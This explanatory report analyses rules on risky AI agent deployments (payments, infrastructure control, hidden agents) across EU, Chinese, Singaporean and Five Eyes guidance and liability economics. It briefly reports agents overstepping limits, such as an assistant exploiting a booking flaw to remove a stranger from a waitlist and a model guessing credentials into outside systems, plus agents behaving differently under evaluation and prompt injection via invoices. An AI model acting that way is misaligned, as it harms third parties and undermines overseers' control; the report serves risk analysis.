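# Forbidden deployments of AI agents: unrestricted payments, unsupervised infrastructure control and hidden background agents

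## What is a forbidden deployment category?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools in pursuit of a goal, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. Companies and public bodies use agents to pay suppliers, adjust equipment and work through long tasks without a person watching each step. A forbidden deployment category is a type of use that lawmakers, security agencies or business partners consider so risky that they prohibit it, either permanently or until the operator can show that the controls on the agent work. Three examples are letting agents move money without limits, letting AI run critical infrastructure with nobody in charge, and running agents without the knowledge of the people they affect.

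### Agents, tools and permissions

The manager of a small office building might set up an AI assistant to pay the building's bills, change the heating and keep working overnight. The assistant is built around a large language model, a program trained on text. The model only produces text, so it cannot do any of this by itself. The assistant can act because other software treats some of that text as commands. When the model writes an instruction to pay €640 to the electricity company, a connecting program passes it to the bank, the bank moves the money, and the model receives a confirmation to process before its next step. Each such connection is called a tool. This assistant has tools for the bank, the heating controller and the inbox where the bills arrive. It also has a stored memory and a timer that starts it at midnight.

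A permission is a right to do a particular thing through a tool. The bank connection might accept any transfer the assistant requests, or only transfers to four named suppliers. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies call permissions "privileges" and write that they directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce. Their examples of overly broad permissions are a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

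A forbidden deployment category is a way of using AI, defined by what the system can do, what it has access to and which controls are missing. A deployment must meet all three conditions to belong to the category. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. If the assistant only drafts payments and a manager releases them, few people would object. If it can pay by itself, but only to four approved suppliers and only up to a monthly cap set at the bank, the cap limits how much a mistake can lose. Without the cap and the supplier list, the deployment belongs to a forbidden category, even though the model is the same. A far more capable model with no access to the bank account would fall outside that category.

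The agencies describe a hypothetical case with all three parts. An organisation lets an agent handle procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors (the ability). To reduce friction, it gives the agent access to its financial systems, email and contract files (the access), and it reviews those permissions only once, on the day of deployment (the missing control). An attacker then breaks into a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's permissions, including those to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few rights manipulates a system that has many. A better model might resist some of the attacker's requests, but narrower permissions would have limited the loss either way.

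### The three patterns

An unrestricted transaction is a payment or trade that an agent can make with no enforced limit on amount, payee, purpose or time. A limit is enforced if it holds whatever the model writes, as when the bank refuses transfers above €1,000. If the manager only types that limit into the assistant's instructions, it holds only while the model follows them, and an outsider can try to override them with text hidden in an invoice, a technique called prompt injection. The agencies are asking for enforced limits when they call for constraints "that agents cannot override".

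Unsupervised control means AI that changes the state of a physical or digital system while nobody is both able and obliged to intervene in time. If a building's radiators go cold at night, a caretaker who is asleep with the phone off is responsible for the heating but unable to act, while a tenant who notices may be able to reach the boiler switch but has no duty to use it. How quickly someone must intervene depends on the equipment. A building cools over hours, so a check at breakfast may be enough, while a circuit breaker acts in a fraction of a second. Unsupervised control therefore matters most for operational technology, the hardware and software that monitors and moves physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Agents also make supervision harder because, as the agencies warn, their processes can run faster than people can monitor them.

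A hidden background agent keeps acting without the knowledge of the user, the device owner or another person entitled to know. The assistant becomes hidden if it carries on after the manager closes the application and believes the work has stopped. It is not hidden when it works overnight on a timer, because the manager set the timer and knows about it. An agent can also be hidden from only some of the people entitled to know. An employee who installs an agent on a company laptop knows that it is running, but the company may not. The concealment does not have to be intentional. Agents can start secondary tasks and create further agents to carry them out, and the agencies note that operators cannot always see this happening.

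This report groups these three patterns for analysis, but no statute lists them together. The rules behind them come from payment law and contracts, infrastructure regulation, and rules on notice, consent and access to other people's devices, and they differ in strength.

### Three kinds of rule

The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 prohibits the practices in the top category. Next are high-risk systems, which the Act allows subject to a long set of duties, followed by systems whose providers or users mainly have disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Most AI systems fall below all these categories and carry very few obligations. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models on which agents usually run. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the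 EU AI Act*, traces the scheme to a recital under which rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risk, and describes the prohibited practices as those nobody can use without endangering fundamental rights.

An absolute prohibition is a ban that no safeguard can lift. The original Article 5 contained eight prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, lists them:

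- harmful manipulation and deception;
- exploitation of vulnerable people;
- social scoring;
- prediction of crimes from a person's profile alone;
- untargeted scraping of facial images;
- inference of emotions at work or in education;
- biometric sorting by sensitive traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation;
- live biometric identification by police in public places.

One of the regulator's examples is a call centre that uses webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger. More accurate software would not make this lawful, and neither would having a supervisor check each result. Medical and safety uses are exempt, but the exemption depends on the system's purpose, not on how well the employer controls it.

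Some of Article 5's bans are less strict. The ban on crime prediction does not apply where the AI supports a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts, so human involvement can affect whether a use is banned. Police may use live biometric identification in narrowly defined situations, subject to safeguards set out in the article.

A conditional prohibition bans a deployment until whoever wants to deploy the system shows that stated controls work. EU lawmakers added a rule very close to this to Article 5 in July 2026. The amending law introduced two prohibitions, on AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under its full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may never market a system intended to produce such material. If a system could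 produce it but isn't intended to, the provider breaks the law only if the outcome is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and correct misuse.

The second situation is much like a deployment category because it combines an ability with a missing control. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, taking into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. Examples include filters, refusal training and abuse detection. Article 5 has no such test for agents that make payments or operate machinery, but the amendment shows that a conditional ban can be written into the Act's strictest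 tier.

Under permission with duties, by contrast, the operator may go ahead but must meet certain obligations. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in Annex III, the Act's main high-risk list: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Providers in these areas must meet requirements on data quality, technical documentation and cybersecurity, among others, and separate articles deal with infrastructure and human oversight. The difference from a conditional prohibition is smaller than the labels suggest, because permission with duties also requires proof. A provider's documentation must demonstrate compliance, and the system must go through a conformity assessment.

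The 2026 amendment moved the start of the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in products under EU safety legislation to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers' reasons included late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. As of December 2026, Article 5 does not prohibit an AI system that controls a water utility's pumps, and the Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to it, though other laws may still apply to the utility.

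### What Article 5 leaves out

The current Article 5 has ten prohibitions, and none names any of the three patterns. Lawmakers added two of the prohibitions in response to the spread of "nudification" applications, and the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) dates these additions to 2 December 2026. The Act requires regular review of Article 5, so agents could be added later, but the first revision did not include them.

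An agent can still breach Article 5 by what it does. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act neither legally defines agents nor gives them a separate category, but that its definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are wide enough to cover them. It identifies the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploitation of vulnerabilities as especially relevant. Both bans are narrower than they may sound because, as the Bundesnetzagentur stresses, all the conditions of each must be met. For manipulation, these include a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, a material distortion of someone's behaviour, and significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it.

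The Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation leave most of these deployments uncovered. The manipulation ban does not apply to an agent that secretly runs on a laptop and copies files unless it also distorts somebody's behaviour. The regulator's examples of exploitation include AI that targets older people with scams, but an agent with unlimited access to its own user's bank account does not target anyone in this way if it handles the money honestly but badly. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, adds transparency duties for agents that interact with people or generate content. Those duties include telling people that they are talking to a machine, but not revealing every process running in the background.

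The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported in September that legal experts were questioning how far the existing powers extend, after AI models being tested at several companies had reached real outside systems. In Google's case, a Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test by finding information online and guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. These incidents concern testing more than deployment, but they show why it is unsettled how far the Act covers agents, and why the most direct official statements about agents have come from outside the Act.

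### The six-agency guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the broadest of these statements in the English-speaking world. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, announced it on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and mainly covers agents built on large language models.

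Its central advice is that organisations should never give an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the first part is an absolute rule and would forbid giving an agent free use of a company's accounts. The second part depends on what counts as low risk, which the agencies largely leave each organisation to decide. They ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For the office building, reading meters and sorting invoices would easily count as low risk. Setting the temperature might also count as low risk there, but not in a hospital.

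Under the heading of progressive deployment, the agencies recommend starting with restricted access and widening an agent's permissions in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw them. Throughout, people should approve high-impact actions before the agent carries them out. The designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should not be able to change its own permissions.

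These parts are in some tension. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for the agencies' advice to seek agreement among several agents, as well as a person's approval, for high-stakes actions. The guidance makes most sense as a conditional prohibition, under which organisations begin with low-risk tasks and go further only as evidence accumulates. But the agencies do not state what evidence would be enough. They conclude by advising organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", and give no date or threshold. They also concede that weaknesses in present evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An organisation that follows the advice strictly could remain at the first stage for a long time, while a less cautious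 one could declare its own evaluations good enough.

Neither would break a law by doing so. CISA describes the guidance's contents as recommendations, and the guidance ends with a disclaimer that readers should not treat the material as legal advice. An operator has to follow it only if something else, such as a contract or a sector regulator's rule, requires it.

### China's Implementation Opinions

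A week later, on 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued a set of Implementation Opinions on AI agents together with the country's economic planning commission and its industry ministry. The text covers similar ground to the six-agency guidance but has a different purpose. The three bodies want agents in wide use, including in manufacturing, energy and finance, and they want rules that make this manageable. In the Cyberspace Administration's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over agents' behaviour as the risks that prompted the document. The official also tied it to a government programme that aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027.

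Item 6, on decision-making authority, is the most relevant provision here. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, it calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them, and an agent may not go beyond what its user has authorised. For the office assistant, only the manager might be allowed to sign a new energy contract, paying an unusual bill might need authorisation, and the assistant might decide alone to lower the heating by a degree at night.

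That allocation is only an illustration, because item 6 does not assign any decisions to the three classes. It states only that the boundaries must be drawn. Geopolitechs notes that whether an agent may place orders, make payments, delete files or control industrial equipment could become a regulatory question rather than a product feature. Item 11 partly indicates who will decide. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators are to determine where agents may operate, and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls. For entertainment and office work, the text relies on self-assessment, reporting and platform rules.

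The Chinese text comes closer than Article 5 to addressing all three patterns. Its limits of authorisation are relevant to payments, its sector controls to infrastructure, and its user's right to know to hidden agents. However, item 6 contains no comparable right for the owner of a device that somebody else uses.

Accounts differ on whether any of this is enforceable. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao counts the measures on agents among three regulatory developments of July 2026 and sees in them a shift towards "detailed, operational and risk-based rules". Others treat the Opinions as policy. Xinhua calls them guidelines in the title of *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The lawyer Wang Xinrui, in comments collected in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, reads them as a supporting document for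 the adoption programme, with legislation to follow. *AI laws and regulation in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, finds no dedicated AI law in force, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry lists the Opinions as adopted on 8 May but gives no later date of entry into force.

The wording favours the policy reading. Much of the text directs officials to study, explore or encourage, and its provisions on filing, testing and recalls refer to existing laws, regulations and standards for the authority to impose them. A developer whose agent exceeded a user's authorisation would probably be held accountable under another law, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Wang points out, however, that the text is aimed at governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and large platforms, and gives them rules for pilots, testing and rollout. A state-owned utility planning its first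 agent may well treat the three classes of decision as binding, even if a court could not yet do so.

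## Why forbid a deployment before it has done harm?

Most law on accidents operates after the event. A company that causes damage may have to pay for it, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful. A prohibition stops the company from starting at all, even if its agent would never have hurt anyone, so it needs a stronger justification than the fact that agents sometimes go wrong. The usual argument combines five claims:

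1. Some of the harms that agents can do are very large or impossible to undo.
2. Agents still fail in ways that their makers do not predict.
3. They act faster than people notice.
4. Compensation afterwards is often impossible or far too small.
5. Waiting costs less than the harm it avoids.

Few agents fit all five. An assistant that sorts invoices, for example, fits hardly any. The argument therefore supports forbidding certain categories of deployment but gives little reason to forbid agents in general.

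### Surprising, fast and hard to undo

In August 2026 an Australian man's AI assistant removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the man had asked for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the assistant found a security flaw that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it used this flaw to remove the stranger. The day after the story broke, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it.

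Nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to cheat. The directorate classes the behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves its objective but conflicts with what the user meant. The six-agency guidance, which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote, gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes, in which an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because installing them requires a reboot. The guidance says such surprises make it hard to assess the risks fully before deployment. It also warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluation, so a clean test result is weaker evidence for an agent than for a machine that can't do this.

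The gym could presumably have put the stranger back on the list by hand, so it matters what "irreversible" means. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. He distinguishes two more useful meanings: a step can close off choices that people may later want, or it can cause a loss that is different in kind from ordinary ones, such as the extinction of a species.

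Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) sets out a more practical test in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), based on how easily someone can reverse an agent's changes. An agent that books a meeting at the wrong time can rebook it, but one that emails people outside the organisation cannot take the message back, and a contract or sale creates obligations to others. By this test the waiting-list case was mild, because a person could probably correct the mistake even though the agent could not.

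Agents can act faster than the people monitoring them, which makes mistakes harder to correct. IMDA warns that people who oversee agents continuously can tire of alerts or start trusting the machine too readily. One mistake can also cause others. In one of IMDA's examples, an agent invents a stock figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small. A clerk can cancel those orders if they are held until morning, but if the agent pays the suppliers immediately, the company has to ask for its money back.

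### When paying afterwards is not enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for choosing between liability after an accident and regulation before it: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Companies usually know more about their own risks than a regulator does, which is a reason to hold them liable for harm instead of forbidding a deployment in advance. The manager of an office building knows which suppliers the building pays and how much damage a wrong transfer would do, while a regulator has to write one rule for thousands of offices, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. The manager's advantage is smaller with AI agents, because even their makers cannot fully predict what they will do. A security agency that collects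 incident reports from many companies may have a better idea of how often agents fail in general than any one user does.

The threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to take care if it could not pay for all the harm it might do, or might never be sued. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows why. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm if one happens. The socially optimal level of care minimises x + p(x)h. But a company with assets y, which faces a lawsuit with probability q, will minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), because it cannot lose more than it owns and may never be sued. Suppose its agent could do €10 million of harm, its assets are €1 million and the chance of a lawsuit is one half. The company then has an incentive to take only as much care as it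 would if the harm were €500,000, a twentieth of the true figure.

Administrative cost again favours liability, though less clearly. Liability has the advantage because courts examine a company's conduct only if harm occurs, whereas a regulator normally checks compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong (Shavell, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, 2012). Once there is a case, however, liability is expensive. Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that the legal process consumes at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive.

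These considerations support some of the three bans more strongly than others. An AI system that shuts down a city's water could cause far more damage than its operator could pay for, spread over so many households that few would find it worthwhile to sue. With a hidden background agent, the main problem is that victims may never learn what happened. The case for a ban is weakest for payments, because a user whose chosen agent drains their account bears the loss and so already has a strong reason to be careful. It is stronger when the agent handles other people's money.

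Negligence law makes injurers pay only if they took less than reasonable care, so a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The law therefore gives it no reason to run fewer agents. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays regardless of fault, would correct this, but only for companies that can afford the damages.

In the 1983 model, regulation is a standard of care that parties must meet before engaging in an activity, which is very close to a conditional prohibition. Regulation is better than liability in the model when q or y is low enough, or when companies' risks are similar enough for one rule to fit them. In most other cases, it is better to use both, with a more lenient standard than regulation alone would need. The model does not support an absolute ban, because any party that meets the standard may go ahead.

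### What waiting is worth

Even if compensation fails, forbidding a deployment makes sense only if the benefit of waiting exceeds its cost. Suppose an agent would earn its operator 10 a year for two years if it is safe, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is unsafe and deploying it loses 200. On average, deploying now is worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = −2.

If the operator waits a year, learns whether the agent is safe and deploys it only if it is, the average result is

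0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting wins by 11, although the agent is very probably safe.

If an enforced limit caps the loss at 20, deploying now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, while waiting is still worth 9, so a ban would cost the operator 7. The two choices are worth the same when the possible loss is 90. Between 90 and 180, deploying at once would make money on average, but waiting would make more. This matches a general result in the economics of irreversible investment, that a firm that cannot recover its investment should usually want more than a positive expected return before it commits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this result to companies adopting AI.

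Sunstein applies the idea to public policy. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. In the example, the premium is the first year's income.

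The example assumes that the operator finds out during the year whether the agent is safe. If the operator learns nothing, deploying in the second year is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, and the best choice is never to deploy. If someone instead develops a test that passes every safe agent but catches only some unsafe ones, it must catch more than 55 per cent of the unsafe ones for deployment to be worthwhile. A prohibition is therefore worth much more if somebody uses the time to find out whether the controls work.

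### Four objections

Many weaknesses appear only in use, so one objection to banning a deployment in advance is that the ban also prevents the testing that would reveal them. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* supports part of this objection, since in its model a company that only waits learns nothing specific to its own organisation. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by doing from learning by waiting and treat both as real, since some dangers appear only as use grows and others only after enough time has passed.

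The reply is to run a small trial. In the first version of the example, with a possible loss of 200, suppose the operator runs the agent at a tenth of full scale for the first year. The trial earns 1 if the agent is safe, loses 20 if it is not, and shows which it is. Its expected value is 0.9 × (1 + 10) − 0.1 × 20 = 7.9. That is slightly worse than waiting if waiting alone would have revealed whether the agent was safe, and much better if it would have revealed nothing. Staged release follows the same logic. But the trial must limit the possible loss. An agent that adjusts one pump with an operator beside it meets that condition, but an agent with the password to the company's main account may not, even if the operator expects it to make few payments.

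Sunstein raises a different objection in an earlier paper, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), which is that precaution ignores the harms of delay. He attacks the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk and requires regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because inaction creates risks too. If an agent would detect gas leaks sooner than tired employees do, keeping it out of the control room is also dangerous. Sunstein thinks people overlook such dangers partly because losses from a new activity upset them more than missing out on its benefits.

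The objection applies to a conditional prohibition, which puts the burden of proof on the operator. But it is decisive only against a rule that ignores the losses from waiting. The two-year example counts the income lost by waiting, and deploying immediately becomes the better choice once the possible loss from deployment is small. Sunstein's later argument for buying an option rests on the same comparison. To meet the objection, regulators would still have to estimate the losses from delay for each category, including any accidents the agent would have prevented.

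Others think existing law suffices. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm, needs targeted refinements for agents rather than an overhaul. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities among the doctrines American courts can already use, and says that employers' liability for their employees might plausibly extend to agents that act for a designer or user.

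The default in the United States is still negligence, however, and according to an analysis in Lawfare, the victim must then prove that the developer or user acted unreasonably. An agent's unpredictability can help the defendant, because it is harder to blame someone for failing to prevent what nobody foresaw. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence for the most advanced AI, but expects tort law to govern this field largely because regulation in advance is so weak. Better liability rules don't help once the damages exceed what the defendant owns. An essay in Noema describes the extreme case of an AI system that kills a million people, in which the award would bankrupt the company that made it.

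A prohibition may also outlast the weaknesses that justified it, because agents change quickly. In early 2025, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own, for fear that one might empty a bank account. By May 2026, IMDA was listing technical protocols for shopping by agents from OpenAI, Google and Alipay. It isn't possible to tell from the dates alone whether a law that had copied the companies' caution in 2025 would by then have been blocking purchases that new controls had made safe or protecting people from a market that had moved too fast.

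Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit as an alternative to a fixed ban. In each period the regulator caps how widely a technology may spread, and it revises the cap as use and the passage of time provide evidence. The company pays a penalty only if it exceeds the cap, and that penalty is prohibitive. The regulator chooses the cap it would want if it ran the technology itself. A company that stays below the cap can still stop if bad news comes, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show mathematically that this caution never leaves the public worse off on average. The cap therefore gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator does not know what the company knows or how much it cares about harm to others. It is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway.

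The proof assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has spread and can enforce the cap at once. Legislatures rarely move that fast. A conditional prohibition can come close to that speed if the law states the test for lifting it and lets a specialist authority decide when an operator has passed. The objection applies more strongly to the six-agency guidance, which names no such test.

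### How much to forbid

Mitchell and her co-authors, all at the AI company Hugging Face, take the most restrictive of the prominent positions. They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses which tools to use and when to continue. A fully autonomous agent, the highest level, can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. They reviewed products and research to see how each level affects 14 values, including safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that risks to people grow with autonomy, and they found no clear benefit in the highest level. They therefore oppose even developing fully autonomous agents, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that people still partly control.

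The review also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles and people caught the error only by checking other warning systems. The episode is good evidence for keeping a person between a warning and a missile launch, but weak evidence about office software. The review sorts and weighs arguments and does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm. Its top level, full autonomy, also differs from the categories in this report. An agent that can use only a bank's transfer function is far from fully autonomous on the review's scale, but it can still empty the account if there is no cap on the amount.

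Singapore asks organisations to judge each use separately. The first version of its framework appeared on 22 January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the digital ministry, MDDI. IMDA published a revision on 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends that organisations weigh likelihood and impact before deploying an agent, limit its tools and access, and roll it out gradually. It acknowledges that people cannot continuously watch every agent at scale, and reserves human approval for important checkpoints such as irreversible actions. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

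One of the framework's case studies resembles a conditional prohibition inside a company. Dayos, a business software firm, replaced its IT help desk system with an agent and scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It may not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use. Dayos says it will reconsider that last group as safeguards improve and are shown to work in real environments. The switch cut its licensing costs by $121,000 a year, so the company got most of the benefit without giving the agent the riskiest work. The case study gives no error rates, so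 it is better evidence that such tiers are practical than that they are safe.

Geopolitechs describes China's approach as more "deploy first, govern along the way" than "pause first, govern first". It reports that many Chinese experts think the worst scenarios assume agents with unlimited resources and permissions, when in practice people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings and shutdown mechanisms. In the two-year example, they would expect the loss to stop at 20 rather than reach 200. If they are right about a particular deployment, banning it wastes a year.

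The slogan fits some parts of the Chinese economy better than others. The Implementation Opinions call for gradual deployment, with a stricter tier for sensitive sectors. Under that tier, an agent for the power grid would probably have to wait until regulators approved that use, while an office assistant would not.

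## When is a payment by an AI agent authorised?

A payment is authorised if the account holder consented to it, and unrestricted if no enforced limit applies to it. If a user gives an assistant free use of a bank account, every payment it makes is unrestricted, but the user has arguably consented to all of them. A thief who buys a coffee with a stolen card makes an unauthorised payment, even though it is well within the card's limits. Payment law deals mostly with consent and with who bears the loss when there was none. It still blocks many agents, because in some countries the procedure for proving consent also fixes the amount and the payee.

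### Five limits

An owner can limit how much an agent pays, to whom, for what purpose and during which period, and can keep the power to revoke its permission. Read literally, the definition of an unrestricted transaction would exempt an agent with any one of these limits, even a rule that it may shop only on weekdays. A more useful test is whether the enforced limits together cap what the owner can lose before somebody stops the agent. If each payment can be at most c, and the agent can make n payments before a revocation takes effect, the owner can lose up to

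c × n,

or all the money in the account if that is less. A cap of €50 per payment sounds safe, but an agent that pays once a second for ten minutes can spend €30,000.

Four familiar and less familiar arrangements compare as follows.

| | Amount | Payee | Purpose | Time | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing order for rent | Fixed | Fixed | Unchecked | Monthly | Payer can cancel |
| Trading algorithm | Capped by the firm's controls | Open | Set by the strategy | Market hours | Firm can cancel all orders |
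| Agent told to "buy the cheapest flight" | Open | Open | In the instruction only | Open | Only before purchase |
| Agent with its own crypto wallet | The wallet's balance | Open | Open | Open | Owner can remove what is left |

The standing order is clearly restricted, even though the bank doesn't check what the money is for, because the amount, the payee and the monthly interval limit the loss.

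A trading algorithm buys from whoever is selling, so only the other limits can restrict it. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to cap the value and volume of orders and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. In 2012, faulty software lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the account involved had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control on its overall exposure. Knight's trades were therefore unrestricted by the test above.

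The flight instruction also sets no maximum price. An agent told to buy the cheapest ticket follows that instruction even if it buys the only seat left for €2,300. Adding "at most €300" creates an enforced limit only if the card is set to decline higher charges.

The crypto wallet looks like the most dangerous of the four when it has a large balance or automatic top-ups, because a blockchain accepts any transfer signed with the wallet's private key, and no bank can refuse or reverse it. A wallet that holds $20 and isn't topped up can lose only $20. According to a report by the trading firm Keyrock, cited by the blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026), AI agents made 176 million blockchain transactions between May 2025 and April 2026, worth just over $73 million in total. That is an average of about 41 cents each, though a few transfers could have been very large.

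### Approval tied to an amount and a payee

In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. For most electronic payments, the payer's bank must also use strong customer authentication, which confirms who is paying through at least two of three independent factors: something only the payer knows, such as a password; something only the payer has, such as a phone; and something the payer is, such as a fingerprint. The United Kingdom kept this procedure after leaving the EU.

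For online payments, the procedure confirms the payment as well as the payer's identity. The bank shows the payer the amount and the payee, and the payer's approval produces a code that works only for that amount and payee. Suppose the manager of an office building approves a payment of €640 to the electricity company. If the building's AI assistant then raises the sum to €740, or replaces the account number with one from a forged invoice, the bank has no valid approval and should refuse the payment.

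An agent can therefore fill a shopping basket, but it normally can't pay without its owner. Approving "up to €300 at whichever airline is cheapest" in advance doesn't solve this, because nobody knows the payee yet. The owner could give the agent the password and forward the security codes, but customers have a duty to keep these safe. A customer who breaks that duty deliberately or through gross negligence can lose the usual protection against unauthorised payments.

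In the EU, banks may skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, within a running limit on their total or number, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. They may also skip it for payments to anyone the payer has put on a list of trusted beneficiaries. This last exemption does not limit the amount, so an assistant could overpay the electricity company many times over without needing a new approval. The bank decides whether to use an exemption, and it generally bears the loss from an unauthorised payment if it did not require strong authentication.

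The most important exception for agents covers payments under a prior mandate. A customer who subscribes to a streaming service approves the arrangement once, with strong authentication, and the service then charges the card each month. The law treats the payee as the initiator of these charges, so the customer doesn't have to approve each one. An online shop could try the same method with agents. The owner would sign a mandate, the agent would place orders, and the shop would charge the stored card.

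This probably does not work for ordinary shopping. The European Banking Authority accepts the exception where the payee can charge the card without any specific action by the payer to trigger the payment. An agent that chooses a chair and clicks "buy" on its owner's behalf looks a lot like a payer taking such an action. If regulators see it that way, each purchase needs its own approval. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* says that agent-initiated payments challenge the assumptions behind strong authentication. It reports that some online platforms have restricted AI agents, while others have changed how they handle fraud and disputed card payments so that agents can buy.

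Strong authentication thus works like a conditional prohibition, although its drafters did not write it for agents. A payment is not allowed to go through until the payer has approved the amount and the payee, or an exception applies. This protects better against a wrong amount than against a bad choice. If the owner approves €280 for a flight to the wrong city, the authentication code will still match the amount and the payee.

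The EU is replacing most of PSD2's rules on payments with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council and the European Parliament reached political agreement on it in November 2025, but the new rules apply only after a transition period, so PSD2 still governs payments in December 2026. The regulation keeps strong authentication. It also makes technical service providers, which support payments without holding the money, liable if they fail to support this authentication. They must cover the direct financial damage, up to the value of each affected payment. An AI company whose agent passes on payment instructions might count as such a provider, depending on what the agent does.

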